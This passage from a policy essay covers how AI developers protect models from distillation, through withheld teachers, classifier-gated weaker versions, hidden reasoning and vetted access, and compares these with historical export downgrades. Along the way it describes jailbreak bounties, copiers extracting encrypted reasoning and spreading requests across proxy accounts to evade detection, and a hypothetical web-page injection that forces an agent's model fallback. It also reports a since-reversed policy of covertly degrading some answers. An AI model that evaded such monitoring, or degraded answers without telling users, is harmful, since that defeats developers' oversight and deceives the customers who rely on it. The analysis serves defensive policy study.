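When a rival trains on the released student, the student takes the teacher's place in the formula, and the withheld model's loss no longer appears. The formula predicts that the rival's model will approach the released student's loss, not the withheld teacher's, however large the model is and however many answers the rival collects. The protection is therefore only as large as the gap between the teacher and the student. The developer has a commercial reason to close that gap, because customers want the best student it can make.

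Hinton and colleagues' speech recognition results give a rough idea of how much performance is lost each time one model is trained on another. Ten networks averaged together classified 61.1 percent of sound frames correctly, against 58.9 percent for one network. A single student trained on the ten reached 60.8 percent, keeping 86 percent of the improvement. If a rival's copy of that student also kept 86 percent of the student's gain, it would have about three quarters of the original improvement. A rival using an API would probably keep less, since it gets only text.

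Because of the capacity gap, a very small model might learn just as much from the released student as from the teacher, so holding back the teacher does little to hinder a rival training a model of that size. It does more against the rivals that worry American labs, such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 is very large. A large model can make better use of a strong teacher, so Moonshot would lose more by having to train on a weaker one.

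These are extrapolations from experiments on models far smaller than today's frontier models. The formula describes one round of copying with full probabilities, but a rival would be doing the second round with text alone. It also predicts average loss on web text, which may be a poor guide to whether a model can finish a two-day programming job.

A real rival can also combine answers from several companies' public models and then improve its own model by reinforcement learning, so it may end up with a better model than any of those it copied. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive has disputed part of that history, as described below.

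Outsiders would have trouble even recognising a model distilled from another distilled model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* that it is very hard to identify a model's teacher from the model alone, but manageable if the investigator can compare it with an earlier generation of the same model. If the developer withholds the teacher, the investigator cannot test the teacher at all.

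### Unreleased teachers on the record

The clearest public account of an unreleased teacher is Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025), which introduced two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, and credited their quality to distillation from a third, Behemoth. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token. Maverick's initial training used a loss that combined Behemoth's probabilities with the correct next tokens and changed the weight on each as training went on.

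Meta said it was not yet releasing Behemoth because the model was still in training. *The Llama 4 Herd* (January 2026), a set of technical notes, still lists Behemoth as a previewed teacher and not among the open-weight releases. Behemoth was also not the best model of its time. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an early version beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks but trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

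Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, but it also sells larger Gemini models, so Flash does not show that it is holding a teacher back. Its open Gemma models are a slightly better example. Hugging Face quotes the Gemma 3 report as mentioning "a large IT teacher", where IT means instruction-tuned, or trained to follow instructions. That description does not show whether Google was selling that teacher.

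The best-documented case from 2026 is one line in a form that Anthropic filled in under European Union rules. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, states that "Anthropic models not available on the market" generated some of the model's synthetic training data. This confirms that unreleased models helped train a public one, but not that they were larger or stronger than Opus 5. They could have been small specialised models or older versions. The summary also gives no figure for how much of the data they generated.

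Opus 5 shows that a cheaper public model can match a more expensive one on a broad test. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, at an average cost of $2.03 per task, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at $2.75. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model, so Fable 5 is not a student model.

OpenAI filed the same kind of form for its newest generation. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, which means that OpenAI did not start from an older model's weights. That would be true even if another model had written some of the training data.

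Accounts of what happened to Claude 3.5 Opus come from reports, and Anthropic has disputed at least part of them. In December 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus, which performed well, and kept it internal. They said Anthropic used it to write training data and grade answers for an improved version of the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They named no source for this.

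Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to such rumours in January 2025, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. In *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, The Decoder interpreted this as a denial of the reports about 3.5 Opus.

Amodei's denial may apply only to the original 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. He added that Sonnet's training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier, which would be roughly January to April 2024 and fits that version. Patel and colleagues were writing about the new version that Anthropic released in October. Amodei did not distinguish between the two, so his denial could also cover both. Lambert later said that Sonnet learned from Opus, but this does not settle the question because he gave no evidence and was unsure which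 Sonnet it was.

### Why running costs can explain the same choice

Patel and colleagues argued that selling 3.5 Opus made no economic sense once Anthropic had used it to train a much cheaper Sonnet. They did not suggest that Anthropic kept it back to stop rivals from copying it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* cites a similar account from Bloomberg, which said 3.5 Opus was better than existing models but not by enough to justify the cost of running it.

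Behemoth would cost far more to serve than Scout or Maverick, because the computing needed for each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses. Behemoth uses 288 billion per token and the other two use 17 billion each, so Behemoth needs about 17 times as much computing. Few customers would pay 17 times the price for a moderately better answer.

The same model can still be worth running as a teacher. Meta would pay only once for Behemoth to generate a training set of 20 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's, but would have to provide the same computing every day if customers used 20 billion tokens a day. A company could therefore sensibly train a large model, use it to improve small ones and never put it on sale, even if it didn't know about distillation attacks.

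Busbridge and colleagues found that if a company needs only one student and has no other use for the teacher, it gets a better model by spending all its computing power on training the student directly. Training a teacher makes sense when it will have several students, or when the company also wants it for something else, such as internal research. An unreleased teacher is therefore a sign that the company has other uses for it, though these may have nothing to do with rivals.

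Many unreleased teachers are specialist models, usually the same size as the student. Hugging Face reports that several labs now train separate experts in fields such as mathematics and programming, all from the same base model, and then distil them into one general model. NVIDIA used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These teachers are usually better than the student only in their own field, so a company has little reason to sell them separately.

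A company's other choices are better evidence of its motives. Meta published the weights of the smaller models trained on Behemoth, letting anyone study their full output probabilities, which a company mainly worried about copying would be unlikely to do. If running costs were a company's only concern, it could charge enough for the teacher to cover them and would have no need to hide the student's reasoning.

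Anthropic gave the large increase in Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities, not its price, as the reason for not selling it generally. SemiAnalysis put its price per token at perhaps five times that of Opus, partly offset because Mythos needs fewer tokens to solve the same problem. Anthropic has not published the size or running cost of the unnamed models that helped train Opus 5, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept them back to save money, to protect its lead or because nobody would have bought them.

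## Giving the public a weakened version of the same model

A company can also sell its strongest model to everyone and block only some of its abilities, much as governments have long allowed exports of weakened weapons and chips. The main example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026 and has sold since, apart from a suspension connected with a US government order that month. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with some safeguards removed and only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

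Unlike a withheld teacher, Fable gives rivals access to the strongest model itself on any subject that the safeguards leave open. The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for certain kinds of request. At launch, they sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with suspected distillation attempts, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept the two-version design for Fable 5.1 in September, as its *System Card* (2026) for that model describes, and again for Fable 5.2.

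### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 about the shop's falling sales and tells it to include its full internal reasoning in the answer. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files, search results and memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A small detector called a probe screens the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The results from the probe and the second model together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

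Fable answers at full strength when no classifier fires. Under the June design, when the distillation classifier fired, the apps automatically sent the request to Opus 4.8 and told the user which model had answered. The API instead returned a refusal with a reason, and developers could choose to have it retry on a weaker model.

Anthropic has since become stricter about requests like this one. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, puts requests for the model's internal reasoning in a separate category, for which the API offers no fallback. The customer has to reword the request, for instance by asking for a short explanation of the answer. Anthropic also charges for the refused input. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a million refused requests of 500 tokens each would cost $5,000, which a large copier could easily afford.

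When a request falls back to Opus, a copier gets only an Opus answer, which it could have bought directly. But the response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so the copier can discard the Opus answers and train on Fable's. Switching models without saying so would do more damage to the copier's training set, but it would leave honest customers unsure which model they were paying for.

### What the published figures measure

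At launch, Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most or all tasks. The system card describes what each test covered.

| Test | Model attacked | Result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, about 1,000 hours | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks | Cyberattacks |
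| Private bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak | Cyberattacks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | Jailbreak for single questions within hours, partial success on longer tasks after about two more days | Cyberattacks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards | Cyberattacks |

The 1,000 hours were therefore mostly spent on a different model, and Anthropic estimated that figure from about 100,000 attempts. The UK institute's team was still working on its jailbreak when Fable went on sale. The team had not reliably completed any long attack, and it cautioned that the time it had taken did not measure the strength of the safeguards.

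All four tests concern misuse, and none measures protection against copying. The 5 percent figure includes suspected distillation, but it combines all the blocked subjects and counts how often the classifiers fired, not how many copiers they caught.

A safeguard's success against hackers is also weak evidence that it would stop copiers. On ExploitBench, a test of software exploitation, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. That may be soon enough to stop an attack, but a copier would already have saved the answers from earlier turns.

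Someone who wants to copy a model's skill at programming or data analysis needs only answers to permitted questions, unlike a hacker, who needs the model to answer a forbidden one. Anthropic says that Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. This is good for customers, but it also lets a copier whose requests look ordinary learn from Anthropic's strongest model.

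The best evidence from real use is Zhipu's decision to give up on Fable. Zhipu wanted the model's cyber skills, and Anthropic credits its cyber safeguards with spoiling the attempt. Blocking a subject can evidently protect the model's skill in that subject. The episode is much weaker evidence that the distillation classifier could stop someone collecting answers about ordinary code. The drop in harvested data mentioned earlier does concern copying, but it came from limits on access to Claude's reasoning.

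### Why a classifier has to judge patterns

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats distillation detection as monitoring traffic over many requests, because each request looks innocent on its own.

False alarms are the main difficulty, since copiers are rare. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers, and its classifier flags 90 percent of the copiers' accounts and 1 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 900 copiers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to copiers. To raise that share to half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

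A developer can identify copiers much more reliably by counting flags over many requests. Suppose a weaker classifier flags 5 percent of a copier's requests and 1 percent of an honest customer's. After 1,000 requests, the copier's account has about 50 flags and the honest customer's has about 10. If the developer acts at 30 flags, it catches more than 99 percent of copiers and accuses fewer than one honest customer in a million.

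The copier can respond by spreading its requests over more accounts. If each account makes only 20 requests, a copier's account averages one flag and an honest account averages 0.2, a difference too small to tell them apart. The copier now needs 50 times as many accounts, but proxy services can supply them. The developer then has to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic uses metadata to find accounts linked to proxy services and tries to trace them to one organisation before acting. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity.

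The calculation assumes that flags are independent, but in real traffic they would be correlated. A company that has Claude sort 50,000 invoices sends nearly identical requests. If the classifier mistakes one for distillation, it will probably make the same mistake on thousands more.

This kind of detection also requires the developer to keep records. Anthropic required users of its Mythos-class models to let it keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train on the data. Some business customers previously had agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing.

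A developer can reasonably set a looser threshold for distillation than for biology. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, because a single missed answer might help someone make a weapon. In August it narrowed that classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A missed distillation request gives a copier only one training example, so the developer can let doubtful requests through and wait for a pattern. Anthropic lists distillation among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. A low rate is good for honest customers, but a classifier can also achieve one by missing many copiers.

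### Hiding the reasoning

A developer can make permitted answers less useful for training by withholding the reasoning behind them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) trained small student models on a teacher model's full reasoning, on reasoning reworded to be less useful for training, and on final answers alone. The scores below are for a student with 1.5 billion parameters.

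| Training data | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 74.9% | 44.2% |
| Reworded reasoning | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Final answers only | 6.1% | 10.4% |

Part of the fall in the last row probably comes from training the student to answer without reasoning first. A rival that used reinforcement learning to train its own model to reason might lose less. The gap is still large enough to explain why copiers put so much effort into recovering reasoning.

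Showing a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace may give only limited protection against copying. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that student models trained on summaries from commercial models did about as well as those trained on full traces, once reinforcement learning followed. The student models had no more than 3 billion parameters, and the researchers did not attack the companies' most capable models.

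Anthropic's API also returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks. The customer's program cannot read these blocks but sends them back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Copiers found that they could get Claude to reveal a block's contents by altering the earlier part of the conversation.

Anthropic responded with a check, described in its *Preserved thinking*. The API now returns an error unless each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. On Fable 5.1, the check applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because most of the abuse came from new accounts. Anthropic extended it to all accounts with Fable 5.2.

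According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, weaker models also cannot read Fable 5.2's reasoning blocks, and the blocks work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. Someone trying to copy the model therefore cannot take reasoning from a banned account and continue with it in a new, unlinked one.

This also causes problems for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation or change the available tools halfway through, and the check treats such edits as tampering. Developers then have to rewrite their programs or let the API drop the blocks. If the blocks are dropped, Claude loses its earlier reasoning and may use more tokens to recover it.

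In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert suspects that reasoning models have a deep tendency to write out their reasoning, and that removing that tendency completely would make them much less intelligent. Lambert calls this a hypothesis. If it is right, a company can fully protect the reasoning only by selling a worse model.

### Selling products instead of an API

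A company that sold its model only through its own products would avoid some of these problems. The Claude apps and Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, already handle the encrypted blocks, so the new check requires no changes from their users. Without an API, outsiders would have no supported way to send altered conversations.

Participants in the Fable bounty worked inside Claude Code without API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic cites both restrictions as reasons to be cautious about the good results, because real attackers could automate their attempts. The same restrictions would slow a rival trying to copy the model, although it could write software to operate the product automatically.

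Closing the API would also shut out companies that build services on the model. Anthropic has kept Fable available through its API and several cloud platforms.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Rivals had also used Claude as a research assistant, which a classifier for data harvesting does not prevent. Fable 5 launched with another safeguard against requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards.

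This safeguard was invisible. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or lightly retraining it. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026) in *13 posts tagged “claude-mythos”*, estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

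Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. He thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

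Anthropic announced the reversal a day after the launch and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes longer, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. Hiding a safeguard has the same advantage against copiers, but it depends on deceiving every customer whose request the system flags, even by mistake.

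The small share of traffic affected understates the harm to researchers. Suppose an engineer asks Fable to improve a training program and the new version runs no faster. The idea may have been bad, Fable may have made a mistake, or Anthropic may have weakened the answer. The engineer cannot tell which, and will have the same doubt about every failure, even when Anthropic has not weakened the answer. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it "does not fully address the trust that has been broken".

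The restriction remains. *Behold Mythos!*, from the newsletter The Batch, objects to it even when it is visible, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications. Anthropic says the classifier targets a narrow set of tasks and should not affect most AI research.

Visible fallbacks still make the model harder to study. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35 percent of the long tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. It mistook science questions for cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus partway through. Because a log recorded the switches, the evaluators could score the tasks Fable did alone separately from those that also involved Opus. They could not have separated Fable's weakened answers from its normal ones under the original hidden safeguard.

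## Downgraded exports of weapons, encryption, satellite signals and chips

Governments and companies sold weakened versions of strong products long before Fable 5. In most of these older cases, a government mainly wanted to limit what foreign buyers could do with a product and worried less about copying. Enough time has passed to see how long each weakness held buyers back and whom it harmed.

### Tanks and fighter aircraft

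The Soviet Union exported versions of its weapons, nicknamed "monkey models" by the Soviet armed forces, that lacked the best parts but had the same or nearly the same names. They went mainly to friendly states outside the communist bloc, such as Egypt, Iraq and Syria, while Warsaw Pact allies generally received fully capable versions. The export MiG-23MS fighter, for instance, had the radar of the older MiG-21 and could not fire the medium-range missiles that Soviet MiG-23s carried. Iraq's T-72 tanks had weaker turret armour than the Soviet army's newer ones and used older ammunition.

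The downgrade did protect some secrets. Egypt fell out with Moscow in the 1970s and gave several of its MiG-23s to the United States, whose air force flew them against its own pilots in Nevada. The Americans learned from them how the aircraft handled, but nothing about the better radar, which the MS model lacked.

The downgrade limited buyers for less than a decade. By 1982 Syria was flying the MiG-23MF, which had a better radar and medium-range missiles. Owners of the weaker tanks also improved them. Iraq welded extra armour onto some of its T-72s, and the Czech army later rebuilt about 30 export-model T-72s with an Italian fire-control system and a new engine.

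The weaker export versions also hurt the seller's reputation. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks destroyed many Iraqi tanks, including T-72s, with very few losses. Better night sights and crew training explain much of this, but many people concluded that Soviet tanks were poor. Russia soon renamed an improved T-72 the T-90, and many accounts link the new name to Iraq's defeat.

The United States tried something similar with fighters. President Carter restricted exports of front-line aircraft in 1977, and in 1980 he approved development of a less capable fighter for export. General Dynamics replaced the engine in its new F-16 with the General Electric J79, which dated from the 1950s. The resulting F-16/79 had about three quarters of the standard aircraft's thrust. Northrop offered a competing design, the F-20.

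President Reagan relaxed the restrictions in 1981 and began selling the standard F-16 to countries such as Pakistan and Venezuela. Buyers then had little reason to accept the weaker F-16/79. Singapore first chose the F-16/79 but switched to the standard model when Washington offered it. General Dynamics never delivered an F-16/79, and Northrop cancelled the F-20 after building three.

### Export-grade encryption

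Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could get quick permission to export software if they limited its keys to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered an edition with 128-bit keys to American users and one with 40-bit keys to most of the world.

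A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A hundred computers, each testing a million keys a second, could test them all in about three hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same computers would need about 10²³ years to test every 128-bit key.

The US government presumably expected that its own codebreakers could read 40-bit traffic and that few others could. That advantage lasted about three years. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with Netscape's export edition in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

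Netscape's later export browsers contained the full 128-bit encryption code but used it only with approved sites such as banks, and used weaker encryption elsewhere. An Australian programmer, Farrell McKay, wrote a free program called Fortify that let users turn on the full encryption for every site.

Foreign customers could also buy from suppliers outside the United States. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, had estimated in 1996 that the export limits cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits.

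The weak modes stayed in a great deal of software, however, because removing them might have cut off people with old browsers. In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit them. The first attack, FREAK, worked like this:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection with ordinary strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the same network changes the request so that it asks for the export-grade mode.
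3. The website still supports that mode, so it replies with a 512-bit key, the longest that the old rules had allowed for this step.
4. A bug in the browser lets it accept the weak key, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

Breaking a 512-bit key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many websites kept the same key for a long time, so an attacker could break it in advance. The bug affected Apple's Safari and Android's built-in browser, among others. The researchers demonstrated the attack by impersonating the public website of the NSA, which had pressed for weak encryption in exports.

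The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. It worked even on browsers that had no export-grade mode, because the website's weak reply looked like a normal one to the browser. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites with secure connections were vulnerable. After about a week of computing on the number that most of these sites shared, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute.

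These attacks worked on Americans as well as foreigners, even though Americans had always been allowed to use the strong version. The export rules had ended 15 years earlier.

### Satellite navigation

GPS satellites broadcast the time, and a receiver works out its distance from each satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. In March 1990 the Pentagon began adding errors to the public signal, mainly by varying the time on the satellites' clocks. It called this Selective Availability. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), civilian receivers were accurate to within 100 metres 95 percent of the time. The American military and others with keys could remove the error, and the specified accuracy of military receivers was 21 metres. Everyone else, including American civilians, got the less accurate signal.

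Civilian users could undo most of this with differential GPS. Suppose a reference station's exact position is known, so it can calculate that a satellite is 21,000,000 metres away. The satellite's clock is off by about 130 billionths of a second, so the station measures 21,000,040 metres instead. It broadcasts a correction of −40 metres. A nearby ship measures 21,010,043 metres to the same satellite, which the correction reduces to 21,010,003. If the true distance is 21,010,000 metres, the remaining error is 3 metres.

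The correction works because the false clock reading affects every receiver in the area equally. The Pentagon kept changing the error, so stations had to send corrections often. The Pentagon could also falsify the satellites' reported orbits, and corrections for false orbits became less accurate farther from the station. Wide-area systems dealt with this by sending a separate orbit correction for each satellite. The National Research Council noted that commercial and government systems were already accurate to approaching 1 metre in most populated parts of the world, which was better than the military's own specification.

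Pentagon officials replied that an enemy would probably use the degraded signal as it was, because that was easier, and that American forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The committee disagreed and called the degradation "a strategy that ultimately will fail". It said that anyone able to build GPS-guided weapons could also set up a correction station, which took less than an hour to install and was hard to detect. An enemy could also use GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, which had no deliberate error.

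The degraded signal also caused trouble for American forces. The National Research Council recorded that the military bought more than 10,000 civilian receivers for the Gulf War because it did not have enough of its own. Some soldiers also brought receivers from home or got them from their families. The Pentagon turned the degradation off during the war so that these troops would know where they were, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*. Iraqi forces with civilian receivers would also have got the more accurate signal.

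Civilian agencies paid for the policy too. The Federal Aviation Administration, the Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers were all planning correction systems, so the US government was spending money to remove GPS errors it had added itself. The errors also made the aviation system more complex and expensive. The government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* noted that a basic car navigation system could be wrong by a block or two. By 2000, 34 other countries had installed correction beacons.

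In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, President Clinton (2000) promised civilian users up to ten times better accuracy. The degradation ended at midnight on 1 May 2000, after about ten years. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that 95 percent of position readings at a station in Kentucky fell within 45.0 metres on 1 May, before the change, and within 6.3 metres on 3 May.

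The United States found a better way to keep an advantage than weakening GPS everywhere. It kept the separate encrypted signal for its forces, as the committee had recommended, and worked on ways to deny GPS to an enemy in one region. In 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the degradation feature, according to the government's *Selective Availability*. But a second report for Congress in 1995, which Lopez covered for the aviation publisher FlightGlobal, had already found that the degradation made foreign governments reluctant to depend on GPS. The European Union and China later built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, though they had other reasons to want independence and might have done so anyway.

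### Chips cut to fit the export rules

The closest precedent comes from export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, turned the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800 by slowing the links between chips without changing their calculating speed for AI.

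| Chip | Calculating speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 4.8 |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By its own account, the whole process took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running. V3 consists of many small networks, called experts, spread over many chips. The model sends each token to a few experts, so the chips constantly exchange data, and the H800's slower links could have left them idle.

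DeepSeek's engineers reduced this problem in software. They sent each token to experts on at most four machines, and they arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was moving. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 percent, to handle the transfers. A cluster of full H100s would also have needed some capacity for this, so the slower links account for only part of that 15 percent.

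Washington banned both downgraded chips in October 2023, about seven months after the H800 appeared. The new rules no longer limited the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia restored that speed in the H20 and cut the calculating speed to about 15 percent of the H100's. This made the H20 much worse for initial training. It was still good at running models, because generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 read its memory faster than the H100. That also made it useful for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts.

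US policy then changed repeatedly. The government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the H200, an older but full-strength chip. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and charged a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

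This time it was mainly Beijing that held back the chips, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, but by then Chinese-made chips had taken much of the market (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

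Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. By then, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne.

The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The November rule on remote access, described earlier, requires data centres abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high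 risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the new licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

These arrangements may not last long either. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, and the two governments have until 10 January to extend their trade truce, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

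### What carries over to AI models

A buyer can often repair a weakened product, most easily when the missing ability is still inside it but switched off. Netscape's export browser contained the strong encryption, so the program Fortify only had to switch it on. The H20 chip calculates more slowly than the H100, and no program can give it the H100's speed. A smaller public model is more like the H20. Its users can give it better tools or let it try a problem many times, but they cannot unlock the larger model's abilities because the smaller one does not contain them.

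Fable 5 is more like the browser, because the full model is behind the safeguards. But Netscape's customers had the program on their own computers, where Netscape could not see or stop what they did to it. Anthropic keeps Fable's weights on servers it controls, so outsiders can try to get past the safeguards only by sending requests. Anthropic can study those requests and change the safeguards. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this advantage and is in a position much closer to Netscape's.

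Buyers who cannot repair a downgraded product may go to another supplier, as they did with encryption and are starting to do with chips. AI customers can do the same whenever a competitor sells a model as good as the withheld one. The market for the F-16/79 disappeared because the US government started selling the better aircraft. A company that spends heavily on a special weakened model can likewise lose that investment when a policy changes.

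A deliberate weakness can also harm people on the maker's own side. The American soldiers with civilian receivers in 1991 were in much the same position as a hospital security team that has Fable but no approval for Mythos. When the team needs help responding to an attack, the safeguards may give it answers from a weaker model. Approving more defenders solves part of this problem, as issuing more military receivers would have in the Gulf.

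FREAK suggests a less obvious danger, that someone else may learn to trigger the weakness. Fable's classifiers also check search results, so an attacker could in principle put text about hacking on a web page to make a victim's software agent switch to the weaker model when it reads the page. Anthropic tells users when this happens, which limits the damage. An attack that triggered the hidden weakening of AI research answers, which Anthropic dropped in June, would have been more dangerous because the victim would have seen no sign of it.

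### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a tank, an AI model can help a rival build a better one, because the rival can train its own model on the answers. Engineers can take a captured aircraft apart, but they still need factories, materials and years of work to build their own. China signed a licence agreement for the MiG-21 in 1961 and had Soviet kits and some of the documents, yet its own version did not fly until 1966. A lab that collects a model's answers can start training on them immediately and copy the data as often as it likes.

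A downgrade therefore has to serve a different purpose for an AI company. The Soviet Union could export a MiG without its better radar and be confident that the rest of the aircraft would not reveal how that radar worked. By contrast, a student model passes on some of the skills of the withheld model it was trained from, and a version with some subjects blocked can still be useful for training other models to program.

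Chips are more like models than the other exports are, in that both help a rival build AI. But DeepSeek could use each H800 for only one job at a time, and had to buy twice as many to double its computing power. A model's answers can be used to train several other models, and they don't wear out.

Unlike arms sellers, who cannot remotely remove the gun from a tank they have sold, AI companies can close an account or change a model at any time.

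The time scale is also much shorter for AI models. Forty-bit encryption lasted about three years before outsiders publicly broke it, and the GPS degradation lasted ten years despite its leaks. Leicht estimates that followers are only six to nine months behind the leading American labs. Protection that fails after a year might therefore cover a model's entire useful lead, though it would be nearly useless for a fighter aircraft that serves for decades.

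## Selling the strongest models only to vetted customers

A company can restrict who buys its strongest model instead of weakening it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI and Google run similar programmes. All three programmes mainly serve people who defend computer systems. The companies say this is because they worry about criminals using the models to attack such systems. Vetting customers also keeps out anyone who would copy the models, so people disagree about the companies' real reasons.

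### How a customer gets in

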